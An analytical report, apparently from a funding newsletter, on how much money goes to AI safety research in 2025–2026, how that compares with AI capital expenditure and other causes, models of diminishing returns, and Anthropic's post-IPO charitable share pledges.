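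American spending is much lower. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced models, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For the 2026 financial year, Congress directed at least $55 million to NIST's AI research, including "up to" $10 million for CAISI, according to the text quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) treats this ceiling as an allocation of $10 million. For 2027, NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) includes a request to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million, which would still be only about a third of the British institute's regular budget.

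The two institutes together add nearly $100 million to the private total for 2025. The sum excludes most public research grants to universities and the European Union's AI Office, for which there is no comparable figure. Public research grants can also include private money. Open Philanthropy, for example, supplied $5 million of the $20 million for an AI safety programme that America's National Science Foundation set up for 2023 and 2024.

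### What the AI companies spend

The AI companies have disclosed some of their gifts to outside researchers, but they don't appear to publish budgets for their own safety work. The best-known estimate of that spending is McAleese's, from 2023. He multiplied the likely size of the safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture, by twice the typical salary, to allow for overheads. He got $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million, and thought it was probably too low because large AI companies must spend more on computing than non-profits do.

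The same method gives a much higher figure today. He put the cost of each person at OpenAI and Anthropic at $600,000. At that rate, the 105 safety staff he counted in 2025 at those two companies and Google DeepMind would cost $63 million a year, and the 373 people Glass.ai found at four companies would cost $224 million. Salaries have probably risen since 2023, and neither figure includes experiments on the largest models, whose computing costs could exceed the payroll. Adding the lower or the higher figure to the private and government money gives a 2025 total of very roughly $700 million to $900 million.

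The companies' joint fund for outside research is small by comparison. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in 2023 through their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. The forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes over $10 million in funding, of which more than $5 million went to 11 projects chosen from over 100 proposals. Part of the money came from Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and two other foundations. The fund now seems to be winding down.

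Recent corporate gifts have much larger stated values, but they consist largely of services. Nvidia has promised British researchers computing worth $250 million over five years for work on the safety and security of AI agents, and OpenAI and Anthropic are offering the UK's biosecurity programme up to £200 million in credits for their models. The donors presumably value these gifts at the price customers would pay, which is more than the services cost to provide. Researchers who need computing will still benefit, but they can't pay salaries with it.

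### How concentrated the funding is

Coefficient Giving supplied 72% of private AI safety funding in 2025 and will supply about 54% in 2026 if the forecasts hold. Economists often measure concentration by adding the squares of each funder's share. Dividing 1 by that sum gives an "effective number" of funders, which would be ten for a field with ten equal funders. For AI safety it is about 1.8 in 2025 and 3.0 in 2026. The improvement is uncertain because the OpenAI Foundation, Longview and Astralis account for nearly two-thirds of the 2026 money from other funders, and all three figures are estimates or plans.

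There are also fewer major donors than the list of funds suggests. SFF used to rely mainly on Tallinn, but in 2026 he provided $34 million for its main round and Moskovitz provided $29 million. Both men are also backing Lightcone Commons. According to the first announcement, Tallinn would give $10 million if others matched it, and Moskovitz would give about $5 million. If they gave those amounts, they supplied 72% of the money in the two funds. Their gifts and Coefficient Giving's funding together make up about 58% of the 2026 total.

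Smaller funds often depend on the same donors. Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022. BlueDot has raised $71 million, more than a third of it from Coefficient Giving's 2025 grant. The July bulletin observed that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all been in the field for a long time. Public alarm about AI had not yet brought in much money from new donors.

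This makes the field vulnerable to a change in one couple's finances or opinions, much as the Future Fund's grantees were vulnerable to the failure of FTX. It also gives Coefficient Giving's staff great influence over which large projects exist. Among funders that publish their grant sizes, Macroscopic has the next largest maximum, at $15 million, so a team that needs $50 million and fails to persuade Coefficient Giving has few alternatives. The new sources of money may bring conflicts of interest instead. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on the value of a company whose products safety researchers may want to criticise or restrict. Astralis refuses money from the major AI companies and their employees. When Coefficient Giving invests in AI companies, it donates the shares to a malaria charity by default, so that it has no financial stake in the policies it funds.

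Small funders still have some influence on what the large ones can support. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), an appeal for donations, gives the example of Timaeus, a research group that got its initial $143,000 from four donors in Manifund's programme in 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, the organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. An appeal naturally features a success, and Coefficient Giving might have backed Resolution without Timaeus. But Timaeus needed someone to pay for its first year, and a very small grant was enough.

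## How does this compare with spending on AI, on technology and on other kinds of safety?

In 2025, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $720 on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets for every dollar that private donors gave to AI safety. In 2026 the figure should be about $390. Other comparisons for 2026 range from $18 to $3,500 per safety dollar, depending on what is counted as safety spending. The gap is much smaller in research, where roughly one in twelve papers at leading machine learning conferences is about safety.

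### Capital expenditure

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets. The Financial Times put the four companies' capex at about $410 billion for 2025, and after their first-quarter results they planned about $725 billion for 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their latest guidance at $720 to $740 billion. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Alphabet $195 to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 to $145 billion. By the end of September they had spent over $515 billion.

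The $720 figure is 2025 capex divided by that year's $566 million of private giving. For 2026, the middle of the companies' guidance is $730 billion and expected giving is $1.85 billion, which gives about $390. The ratio nearly halves because giving more than triples while capex rises by a little under 80%.

Some of that giving is for later years, but the ratio still improves if we count only the money organisations have to spend each year. On the assumptions used earlier, they would have about $450 million in 2025, or one dollar for every $900 or so of capex, and roughly $1.4 billion in 2026, or one dollar for every $520 or so. Including government money and the AI companies' own safety teams, total safety spending in 2025 was very roughly $700 to $900 million, or one dollar for every $460 to $590 of capex.

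The companies expect to increase their spending again next year, and Fitzgerald thinks their combined capex could reach $1 trillion in 2027. If it does, donors would have to give about $2.5 billion to AI safety that year to keep the ratio the same.

The capex total includes some spending that has little to do with AI. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, Amazon's cloud business accounted for only $51 billion of the company's $79 billion. The total also omits some AI spending by other companies. Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026) reports a Reuters analysis that includes Oracle, a large builder of AI data centres. With Oracle, the total for January to September is $557 billion, about 8% more than for the four companies alone. Rented buildings also make the total harder to interpret. Meta will own only 20% of two data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, which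 are expected to cost $41 billion, and will pay rent to use them.

### Wider denominators

Worldwide spending on AI is several times larger than the four companies' capex. In May, the research company Gartner (2026) forecast $2.59 trillion for 2026, up from $1.76 trillion in 2025. More than half of the 2026 spending is on infrastructure ($1.43 trillion), which includes chips, servers, devices and rented computing. These categories seem to overlap, since a cloud company buys servers and then charges customers to use them. Only $32.6 billion of the total is spent on AI models themselves.

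Total spending on information technology is larger still. *IT spend will breach $7trn for the first time in 2027* (Gibson, 2026) reports Gartner's October forecast of $6.39 trillion for 2026. An earlier release from Gartner (2026) put growth in 2026 at 14.2%, which implies spending of about $5.6 trillion in 2025.

Spending on research and development (R&D) might be a better match for a field that consists mostly of research, but estimates of the world total vary widely. For 2024, the *End of Year Edition* (2025) from the World Intellectual Property Organisation (WIPO), a UN agency, gives just under $3 trillion, while the OECD (2026), a club of mostly rich countries, thinks the total may have reached $3.8 trillion. For 2026, the Straits Times' *AI driving up innovation investment, says UN* (2026) reports a WIPO forecast of $3.4 trillion, while R&D World's *2026 Global R&D Funding Forecast*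 (2026) projects $4.43 trillion from the 40 largest R&D economies alone.

The gap between Chinese and American R&D spending depends on how currencies are converted. At market exchange rates, China spent about half as much as the United States in 2024. After adjusting for what money buys in each country, the OECD found the two roughly equal. It warns that these adjustments reflect prices across the whole economy, and the price of research may differ.

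| Spending | 2025 | 2026 | Per dollar given to AI safety, 2025 | Per dollar given to AI safety, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | – | $32.6 billion | – | $18 |
| Venture capital for AI firms | $270 billion | – | $480 | – |
| Capex of the four companies | $410 billion | $730 billion | $720 | $390 |
| All AI spending | $1.76 trillion | $2.59 trillion | $3,100 | $1,400 |
| World R&D (WIPO) | – | $3.4 trillion | – | $1,800 |
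| All information technology | $5.6 trillion | $6.39 trillion | $9,900 | $3,500 |

(The venture capital figure comes from WIPO's estimate that AI accounted for 53% of the $510 billion in deals in 2025.)

Few of these rows show spending that anyone would be choosing between. Information technology includes office laptops and payroll software, and world R&D includes cancer research and new car engines. When a company buys more laptops, AI safety looks more neglected by comparison, even though AI is no more dangerous. The row for AI models has a different problem, because it measures what customers pay for models rather than what companies spend on developing them.

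### The 1 to 1,000 and 1 to 10,000 ratios

People often claim that the world spends 1,000 or even 10,000 times as much on making AI powerful as on making it safe. The origin of these figures is unclear, but both are easy to reproduce.

The first fits 2024 reasonably well. The third-quarter capex that Fitzgerald reports for 2026 was 84% of what the four companies spent in all of 2024, so they must have spent about $250 billion that year. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024, and Manifund puts the Survival and Flourishing Fund's total at $41 million. That is $1,200 of capex for each dollar from the two funders, and including smaller donors would bring it closer to $1,000.

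There are at least two ways to get a ratio of 1 to 10,000. One is to compare safety spending with all spending on information technology, which gives $9,900 per safety dollar for 2025. The other is to combine figures from different years. Dividing the capex planned for 2026 by the about $80 million that the three main funders gave in 2023 gives more than $9,000 per safety dollar.

The main problem with both ratios is that they use old figures for safety funding. Expected giving in 2026 is more than twenty times the 2023 total, although part of the increase comes from changes in method. On current figures, capex is less than 1,000 times safety funding, while worldwide AI spending is more than 1,000 times safety funding. The 1 to 10,000 ratio no longer fits any row of the table.

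### What the data centres are for

Olson wrote that investment in safety roles looked like a rounding error beside the money going into more powerful AI. That is fair if the money is measured by capital expenditure, but most such spending buys capacity to serve customers. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that "we still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet rent out much of their computing power. Meta has no public cloud business, but *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (International Business Times, 2026) notes that it uses AI to rank posts and target advertisements.

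Capex can also rise without any more research. Meta attributed an increase in its capex forecast this year partly to higher component prices. If memory chips become more expensive, the ratio gets worse even if the number of people working on AI and on its safety stays the same.

Another difficulty is that data centres last for years, whereas a researcher's salary pays for work in the current year. Alphabet says about 65% of its recent spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. The rest went on data centres, which last between seven and 40 years. If all four companies bought in the same proportions and their buildings lasted 20 years, spreading the cost of their 2026 purchases over those lifetimes would give about $92 billion a year for the first six years. Including what they bought in 2024 and 2025 raises the cost for 2026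 to about $175 billion, or $95 for every dollar that donors expect to give to AI safety that year. This calculation is crude, but it cuts the ratio by three-quarters.

Capex may still be a useful comparison. The same chips can often train a new model one month and serve customers the next, so a company with more data centres can also run larger experiments. Some safety work also grows with use, because more users means more attempts at misuse to detect and probably more strange failures to investigate. Spending on capacity is therefore a reasonable guide to how much safety work is needed if safety mainly depends on monitoring AI in use. The number of customers matters much less if the main problem is discovering how to train a model that behaves as intended, because one solution would work for all of them.

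### Researchers against researchers

Comparing numbers of people avoids most of these problems, and papers are the easiest place to start. In the survey of leading machine learning conferences, safety papers made up 8.3% of accepted papers in 2026, or one in twelve, compared with about one in 330 in 2019. ETO's much wider count implies a share of about one in 35.

The 8.3% probably overstates safety's share of research effort, because AI companies keep secret much of their work on making models more capable. Competitors would gain from that work, whereas companies have less reason to hide safety findings.

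Staff numbers at the companies, by contrast, understate the share of technical staff who work on safety. Glass.ai's disputed count of 373 safety staff, among more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, comes to about one in 30. That total includes salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. If only half of the employees do technical work, which is a guess, the share doubles to about one in 15.

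The whole AI safety field has 2,000 to 3,000 people, or about one for every four or five employees at the same four companies. This ratio overstates the field's relative size, because it counts safety researchers everywhere but leaves out people who develop AI at Meta, at Chinese companies and in universities. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that only about 1,000 people work on alignment and control, which is one for every 11 employees.

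Research costs can be estimated in a similar way. At McAleese's figure of $600,000 per person, all 11,000 employees would cost $6.6 billion a year, seven to nine times total safety spending in 2025. This excludes computing for experiments and training. If computing costs three times as much as the employees, the four companies spend about $26 billion a year in total, or around $30 to $40 for every dollar spent on safety.

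These estimates are all imprecise, but they suggest that there is between 10 and 100 times as much research on making AI more capable as there is on safety. That gap is still large, but it is much smaller than the popular ratios imply and would take far less money to close.

### Other kinds of safety

The most direct way to compare AI safety with other causes is by donations. 80,000 Hours estimates philanthropic spending on climate change at $6 to $10 billion a year as of 2024. That is 11 to 18 times what private donors gave to AI safety in 2025, but only three to five times what they may give in 2026. Efforts to end factory farming receive about $400 million a year. AI safety had passed that amount by 2025 and may receive more than four times as much in 2026.

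Among causes that depend on donors, AI safety is no longer unusually small. But donations are only part of the money spent on a problem. Governments and businesses pay for wind farms and flood defences, so philanthropic totals make climate change look much more neglected than it is. The comparison also can't show how much money AI safety needs. Even if climate donors gave the right amount, making AI safe might cost less, or far more.

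Businesses spend much more when they expect to bear the losses themselves. Gartner's forecast for AI spending in 2026 includes $51.3 billion for AI cybersecurity, about 28 times expected giving to AI safety. Some of that money may pay for tools that use AI to protect ordinary computer systems, which would do little to make AI itself safer. A company that suffers a break-in loses money and customers, so it has a stronger incentive to prevent one than to prevent harm that would fall mostly on other people.

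Alphabet and Meta together now spend nearly as much on R&D as the ten largest drugmakers combined, according to R&D World. In both AI and medicine, safety spending can be difficult to separate from the rest. Clinical trials examine whether a drug is safe and whether it works, often in the same patients, so an accountant could classify nearly all of their cost as safety or hardly any of it. Similarly, training an AI model to follow instructions makes it both less dangerous and easier to sell.

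Comparisons with nuclear power and aviation often use the regulator's budget. This leaves out most of the safety work, because the companies that run reactors and aircraft employ their own engineers and maintenance staff. AI's closest counterparts to a regulator are Britain's AI Security Institute and America's CAISI, although, unlike a regulator, neither can keep a product off the market. CAISI's budget of about $10 million for the 2026 financial year is one dollar for every $73,000 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest.

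## Does each added person or dollar do more because the field is small?

Each added person or dollar probably does more because the field is small, but by less than the usual argument implies, and the advantage is shrinking fast. If results grow with the logarithm of funding, the increase in private giving from about $570 million in 2025 to $1.85 billion in 2026 makes the next dollar worth less than a third of what it was. Under other simple models, it is worth anywhere from a twelfth to two and a half times what it was, and nobody has good enough data to choose between them.

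### The neglectedness argument

Effective altruists often compare problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. Coefficient Giving devised this framework, and 80,000 Hours refined it with researchers at Oxford. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* calls the first two factors scale and solvability. Scale is how much good solving the whole problem would do, and solvability is the share of the problem that doubling the resources would solve. Neglectedness depends on how much people already spend on the problem.

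An extra $1 million increases spending by 10% on a problem that already receives $10 million, but by only 0.1% on one that receives $1 billion. If the two problems are equally large and equally solvable, the money does 100 times as much good in the smaller field. According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, solvability used to be a qualitative score. Defining it by the effect of doubling resources makes it possible to multiply scale, solvability and neglectedness into a single estimate of good done per dollar.

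80,000 Hours scores how neglected a problem is, and a tenfold increase in funding lowers the score by two points. A problem that receives $100 million a year scores 6, and one that receives $1 billion scores 4. Hilton put spending on the worst risks from AI at around $50 million in 2020, which would score 6.6. Expected giving in 2026 scores 3.5. Hilton used a stricter definition of relevant spending, so the true fall is probably smaller than 3.1 points. It is still large by the standards of 80,000 Hours, which is reasonably confident that one problem is more pressing than another if its total score is at least four points higher. A problem with a four-point lead in 2020 would have lost about three of those points if its funding had grown as much as AI safety's and nothing else had changed.

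### Why returns might be logarithmic

The main reason to expect diminishing returns is that people take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours' *How to make a difference* gives the example of a malaria charity that sends its first treatments to regions where the disease is most common and medicine is scarcest. As it raises more money, it has to expand into regions where the same treatments save fewer lives. 80,000 Hours thinks these returns most plausibly follow a logarithmic curve, though they could diminish faster or slightly slower.

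On a logarithmic curve, results equal k × ln(R) plus a constant, where R is the resources spent and k depends on the problem. The marginal return is the slope of the curve, k/R. Doubling R adds about 0.69k, whether spending rises from $1 million to $2 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion.

Going from $570 million to $1.85 billion is 1.7 doublings, so the field gains 1.7 times as much as it would from a single doubling. But an extra dollar at $1.85 billion achieves 31% as much as one at $570 million. On average, the added dollars achieve about half as much as the first of them.

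Much of the theory behind this curve comes from Owen Cotton-Barratt, who wrote a series of essays about it at the Future of Humanity Institute in 2014. He starts with a single problem of unknown difficulty, such as building an economical fusion reactor. Solving it takes some amount of resources, D, and spending less achieves nothing. Nobody knows D even to within a factor of ten. He suggests a rough test for this level of uncertainty: no range from X to 10X should have more than a 30% chance of containing D.

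Someone who knows this little about the difficulty, D, should spread their probability fairly evenly across orders of magnitude. D is then about as likely to lie between $1 billion and $2 billion as between $2 billion and $4 billion. If x is the lowest plausible difficulty and y the highest, the chance of success by the time spending reaches z is ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

Suppose, for illustration, that a problem would cost between $10 million and $1 trillion to solve, and that before work starts, each doubling of spending within that range has a 6% chance of being the one that solves it. If $2 billion has been spent without success, the lower costs are ruled out, and the chance that the next doubling, another $2 billion, will be enough rises to 11%. An extra $1 million then has about one chance in 12,000 of solving the problem, compared with about one in 22,000 after $4 billion without success.

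Cotton-Barratt argues that a field made up of many problems, as AI safety is, can have roughly logarithmic returns in practice as well as in expectation. He assumes that the problems' difficulties are spread over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems aren't systematically more valuable, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the others. Under these assumptions, there are about as many $10 million problems as $1 million problems. Solving all the $10 million problems does about as much good as solving all the $1 million ones, but costs ten times as much.

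A logarithmic curve approximates returns reasonably well even if researchers can't tell which problems are easy. In one of Cotton-Barratt's simulations, a field divides its effort equally among 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before. Doubling total effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units divides the marginal return by 1.4, or by 1.9 if there are 200 problems. A logarithmic curve would divide it by 2.

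The assumption about discoveries is doubtful for AI safety. If a reliable way to make very capable models behave as intended would be worth more than everything else combined, the single-problem model fits better.

Some evidence from other fields supports the logarithmic rule. Cotton-Barratt found that the philosopher Nicholas Rescher had reached the same rule in a different way in 1978. Rescher observed that scientists made first-rate discoveries at a steady rate while the resources for science grew exponentially. American drug approvals show a similar pattern, although Cotton-Barratt accepts that a dwindling supply of easy discoveries may not fully explain it.

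His rule is least reliable at the very beginning and end of a field. He cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root of the total in new ones. If AI safety still behaves like a new field, the next dollar is worth 56% of what it was before this year's growth, rather than 31%. The number of first-rate contributors may be a poor measure of progress, though.

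### Which resources to count

These calculations use annual funding, but 80,000 Hours points out that the right period depends on the problem. Malaria nets wear out after about two years, so the relevant figure is how many nets other people are buying now. A vaccine only has to be invented once, so all spending on the research since it began counts.

Much AI safety research is closer to the vaccine. Manifund's database contains $3.5 billion in grants since 2007, including part of 2026. If $1.5 billion of that is from this year, the cumulative total was $2 billion at the start of 2026, and giving $1.85 billion in 2026 would raise it to $3.85 billion. That is just under one doubling, and the next dollar would be worth about half as much as it was at the start of the year.

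The effect of an added dollar also depends on future spending. If other donors would have paid for a piece of research three years later, paying for it now only brings the result forward. That could still be very valuable if transformative AI arrives within those three years, but much less so if it takes decades.

A person and a dollar can also have different marginal returns. Suppose the field needs both people and money, and its effective resources are the square root of the product of the two. With logarithmic returns, the value of another person then depends on the number of people, not the amount of money. If funding more than triples in a year while the number of people grows by 30%, the value of the next dollar falls by about 70%, but the value of the next person falls by only 23%. The exact formula is a guess, but people should generally become more valuable relative to money when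 a field's funding grows faster than its workforce.

### If safety is a contest

The logarithmic model leaves out the companies making AI more powerful. If safety work is in a contest with their work, the chance of a good outcome depends on how safety effort, S, compares with capability effort, C. A simple formula for that chance is S / (S + cC), where c is the amount of safety effort needed to offset one unit of capability effort.

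The marginal return on safety is cC / (S + cC)². When S is small compared with cC, this is roughly 1/(cC), which doesn't depend on S. A very small safety field therefore gets almost the same return from another researcher as a field twice its size.

80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on alignment and control, and that probably fewer than 10,000 researchers work on frontier AI. If the numbers are exactly 1,000 and 10,000, and c is 1, the chance of success is 9%, and another 100 safety researchers would add about 0.8 percentage points. If the safety field doubled first, another 100 would still add about 0.7 points. If capability research doubled instead, the extra 100 safety researchers would add less than 0.5 points, and the chance of success before adding them would fall to just under 5%. Doubling both would leave the chance at 9%.

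The contest could become much more unequal if AI systems take over AI research. 80,000 Hours thinks this could expand the effective research workforce more than 100-fold. With a million researchers' worth of capability work and 1,000 people on safety, the formula gives a 0.1% chance of success. Safety researchers would presumably use AI systems too, so the outcome would depend heavily on how much computing power each side had and how easily AI could do each kind of work.

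The results are also sensitive to c, which nobody has measured. If one safety researcher can offset the work of 100 capability researchers, 1,000 safety researchers already give a 91% chance of success, and adding more helps very little. In that case, more capability research would make an extra safety researcher more valuable, because it would shrink safety research's existing lead.

### If the field needs a critical mass

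Small amounts of work can also achieve almost nothing. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had worked on a vaccine for it, so the problem was completely neglected. But increasing the budget from $1 million to $2 million would hardly have helped, because neither sum could pay to distribute doses to billions of people.

In a simple threshold model, the chance of success is R² / (R² + T²), where R is total spending and T is the spending that gives an even chance. Each added dollar raises that chance by more than the last one did until spending reaches about 58% of T, and by less after that. If T is far above current spending, extra money becomes more valuable as the field grows. If spending has already passed T, the value of extra money falls faster than it would with logarithmic returns.

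80,000 Hours accepts that returns can increase inside organisations, or when fewer than 100 people work on a problem. AI safety as a whole passed that point years ago, but the charity estimates that only tens of people work on many AI risks other than loss of control. The usual argument for working on neglected problems, that each added person does more when few others are involved, may therefore be least certain in the most neglected parts of the field.

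A threshold can be consistent with the logarithmic model. Cotton-Barratt's single problem also has a sharp threshold, and the returns to work on it are logarithmic because nobody knows where the threshold is. The threshold model leads to a different conclusion only if there is good reason to think that success needs much more than the field now spends, as there was for the vaccine.

The table shows how much the next unit of effort is worth after the growth expected in 2026, compared with its value in 2025. The contest rows start from 1,000 safety researchers and 10,000 capability researchers and apply the same 3.2-fold growth to the safety side.

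| Model | Value of the next unit, compared with 2025 |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic, annual funding | 31% |
| Logarithmic, cumulative funding | 52% |
| Square root, annual funding | 56% |
| Contest, capability effort unchanged | 69% |
| Contest, capability effort doubles | 45% |
| Threshold at $5 billion a year | 258% |
| Threshold at $500 million a year | 8% |

These are illustrations, not forecasts. If progress stayed steady while resources grew exponentially, that would favour the logarithmic model. Cotton-Barratt illustrates this with a hypothetical example from medicine. If research funding grows by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, then each 3% increase in funding adds about 0.6 months of healthy life expectancy. AI safety has no agreed measure of progress comparable to life expectancy, and paper counts mostly measure the volume of writing.

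The contest model would be more plausible if safety methods regularly stopped working when companies released more capable models, and researchers had to redo much of their work. A method that kept working on far more capable models would be evidence against it. A threshold, or critical mass, would probably be important if groups of 50 solved problems on which many groups of five, with a similar number of researchers in total, had made no progress.

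Whether an added person or dollar does more because the field is small may well depend on the kind of work. Testing for dangerous abilities has to keep up with each new model, whereas a mathematical proof has to be found only once. Experiments on the largest models need so much computing power that a small grant may achieve nothing.

### What research on science suggests

All these models treat researchers as interchangeable, which they aren't. In 1926, the statistician Alfred Lotka found that the number of scientists who publish n papers is roughly proportional to 1/n², which means about 60% of authors publish only one. The historian Derek de Solla Price later proposed that half of a field's papers come from the square root of its number of authors, so in a field of 2,500 people, 50 would write half the papers.

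Price's rule probably exaggerates how concentrated output is, because it depends on a few authors being extraordinarily prolific. If Lotka's formula holds but nobody writes more than 50 papers, half the papers come from the top tenth of authors, or 250 people. Papers are also an imperfect measure of contribution. Senior scientists often appear as authors on their students' work, and early success attracts money and assistants, so the most prolific authors may not be as far ahead in ability as they are in number of papers.

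Still, people probably differ widely in how much they achieve. 80,000 Hours says that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median. One excellent recruit could therefore matter more than a big increase in headcount, and someone much better suited to another problem may do more good working on that problem, even if it is less neglected.

Even if some researchers produce far more than others, each new recruit adds as much on average as earlier ones did, as long as recruits are still as likely to be exceptional. Returns diminish if the most able people joined first, or if training programmes choose the best applicants and can only grow by accepting weaker ones. Returns could rise if public attention now attracts excellent researchers who would never have considered the field when it was obscure.

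Falling research productivity over time is a separate problem. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors documented it in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), which 80,000 Hours cites for its evidence from crop yields, medicine and semiconductors. The number of researchers needed to double the density of computer chips had risen to more than 18 times its early-1970s level.

One reply is that this depends on how progress is measured. Bloom and his colleagues count every doubling of transistors as equal progress, although going from a billion to two billion adds a million times as many as going from 1,000 to 2,000. If progress is measured by the number of transistors added, researchers have become far more productive. Another reply is that new fields open up as older ones become harder. But the economists found that research productivity fell in the American economy as a whole,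 so new fields hadn't made up for the decline in old ones.

This evidence gives more reason to think AI safety benefits from being young than from being small. A field with few past discoveries may have easy ones left, even if many people have just arrived to look for them. New AI models also create new problems, some of which will be easy at first. But a small field that has worked on the same question for decades may have already made the easy discoveries.

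### Neglected for a good reason?

People may ignore a problem because they have concluded that they can't do much about it. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which causes almost two-thirds of the world's ill health but has only a tiny number of research institutes devoted to it. Many scientists think it is too hard to solve. The charity accepts that neglect is a good sign only when others neglect a problem "for bad reasons".

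The AI safety field may be small for bad reasons. Companies have weak incentives to prevent harm to outsiders, and governments and markets give little weight to future generations, who can't vote or buy anything. Donors who care more than most people about these groups should expect to find opportunities that are good, at least by their own values, and that others have passed over.

These reasons explain why a worthwhile problem might lack money, but they don't show that more money would solve it. Hilton called the problem "moderately tractable, though we're highly uncertain", because progress seemed hard but the field was young and had many possible lines of research. Tractability has to be judged from the research itself, because using low funding as evidence of both neglect and easy solutions would count the same fact twice.

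The recent growth in funding weakens this objection, since large donors and governments have now examined the problem and decided to pay for work on it. But it also makes the field less neglected, which an enthusiastic donor could easily overlook.

Another objection is that the field may only look small because counts leave out safety work done as part of ordinary engineering. Hilton thought that people he didn't count in his estimate did "lots of relevant work".

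80,000 Hours has the same difficulty with ageing, because most progress probably comes from general biomedical research. It usually counts only direct effort and then lowers its estimate of solvability, since doubling a small direct effort achieves less when other researchers have already tried many of the promising ideas. Another option is to count the indirect work too, weighted by how much it helps.

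Counting the safety work done in ordinary engineering can change the result a great deal. If that work is equivalent to $5 billion a year and returns are logarithmic, the marginal value of a donated dollar in 2025 was only a tenth of what counting donations alone would imply. Total effort also rises only from $5.57 billion to $6.85 billion in 2026, so the marginal value of a dollar falls by 19% instead of 69%. If there is a lot of uncounted safety work, an extra dollar was already worth less than the field's apparent size implied, and this year's donations have reduced its value only a little.

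## How much new money may arrive, and can the field use it?

Anthropic, its founders and its employees have pledged shares worth about $250 billion at the listing price to charity and other public purposes. The OpenAI Foundation owns a stake in OpenAI worth roughly another $220 billion. Donors have reserved hardly any of this for AI safety, but under plausible assumptions the field could receive between $1 billion and $10 billion a year in new money by 2028. It could probably use $2 billion to $3 billion a year well by then, so a lack of experienced people may soon limit the field more than a lack of money.

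### The shares pledged so far

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each and began trading on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) examines each of the charitable commitments. The company put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the total, into the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a wholly owned company. Its board may add another 2% each time Anthropic's value rises by half from a baseline, which TechCrunch reports is the listing price.

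About half of Anthropic's staff have joined a scheme in which they pledge shares to charity and the company matches their pledges. Anthropic gives three shares for each share pledged by longer-serving employees, and one for each share pledged by newer staff. TechCrunch estimated that, at a share price of $95, employees had pledged about $23 billion and the match would add about $53 billion.

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80% of their personal equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company's prospectus calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so nobody could enforce them. The founders haven't decided when they will give, how much at a time or to whom.

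The value of all these pledges depends on a volatile share price. The stock fell to $73.85 on 25 November and reached a record $122.18 on 3 December, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*.

| Pledge | Shares, million | Value at $73.85, $ billion | Value at $83, $ billion | Value at $122.18, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 | 63 | 70 | 103 |
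| Company match | about 560 | 41 | 46 | 68 |
| Employees | about 240 | 18 | 20 | 30 |
| Founders | about 1,350 | 100 | 112 | 165 |
| **Total** | **about 3,000** | **about 220** | **about 250** | **about 365** |

(The last three share numbers are the published dollar estimates divided by the share price at the time.)

The pledges gained about $145 billion on paper in eight days, nearly 80 times what the main funders expected to give to AI safety in all of 2026. At its record price, the stock was within 2% of $124.50, the price at which the board may enlarge the Public Benefit Fund. Another 2% of the company would be worth about $42 billion.

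Anthropic says the pledged shares are roughly 20% of the company, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). The figures in the table come to about 17%, so one of the outside estimates may be low.

The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is harder to value. A brief by AI Coachella Valley (2026) puts its stake at about 26% of OpenAI, or roughly $220 billion at the $852 billion valuation investors accepted in March. Each $100 billion change in that valuation changes the stake's value by about $26 billion. The foundation already owns the shares, so it doesn't depend on anyone keeping a promise, but it can spend only what it raises by selling them or borrowing against them.

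### When donors can sell

Lock-up agreements stop most of Anthropic's existing shareholders from selling immediately. Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and may sell another 35% after the company's first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, they need a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Many will have to wait 60 days after making a plan before they can sell.

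The lock-up lasts up to 180 days for most holders, until mid-May 2027, but could end sooner if Anthropic publishes its first-quarter results before then. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* describes the prospectus's schedule for releasing shares in more than a dozen steps. The largest release, of up to 3 billion shares, comes when the lock-up ends.

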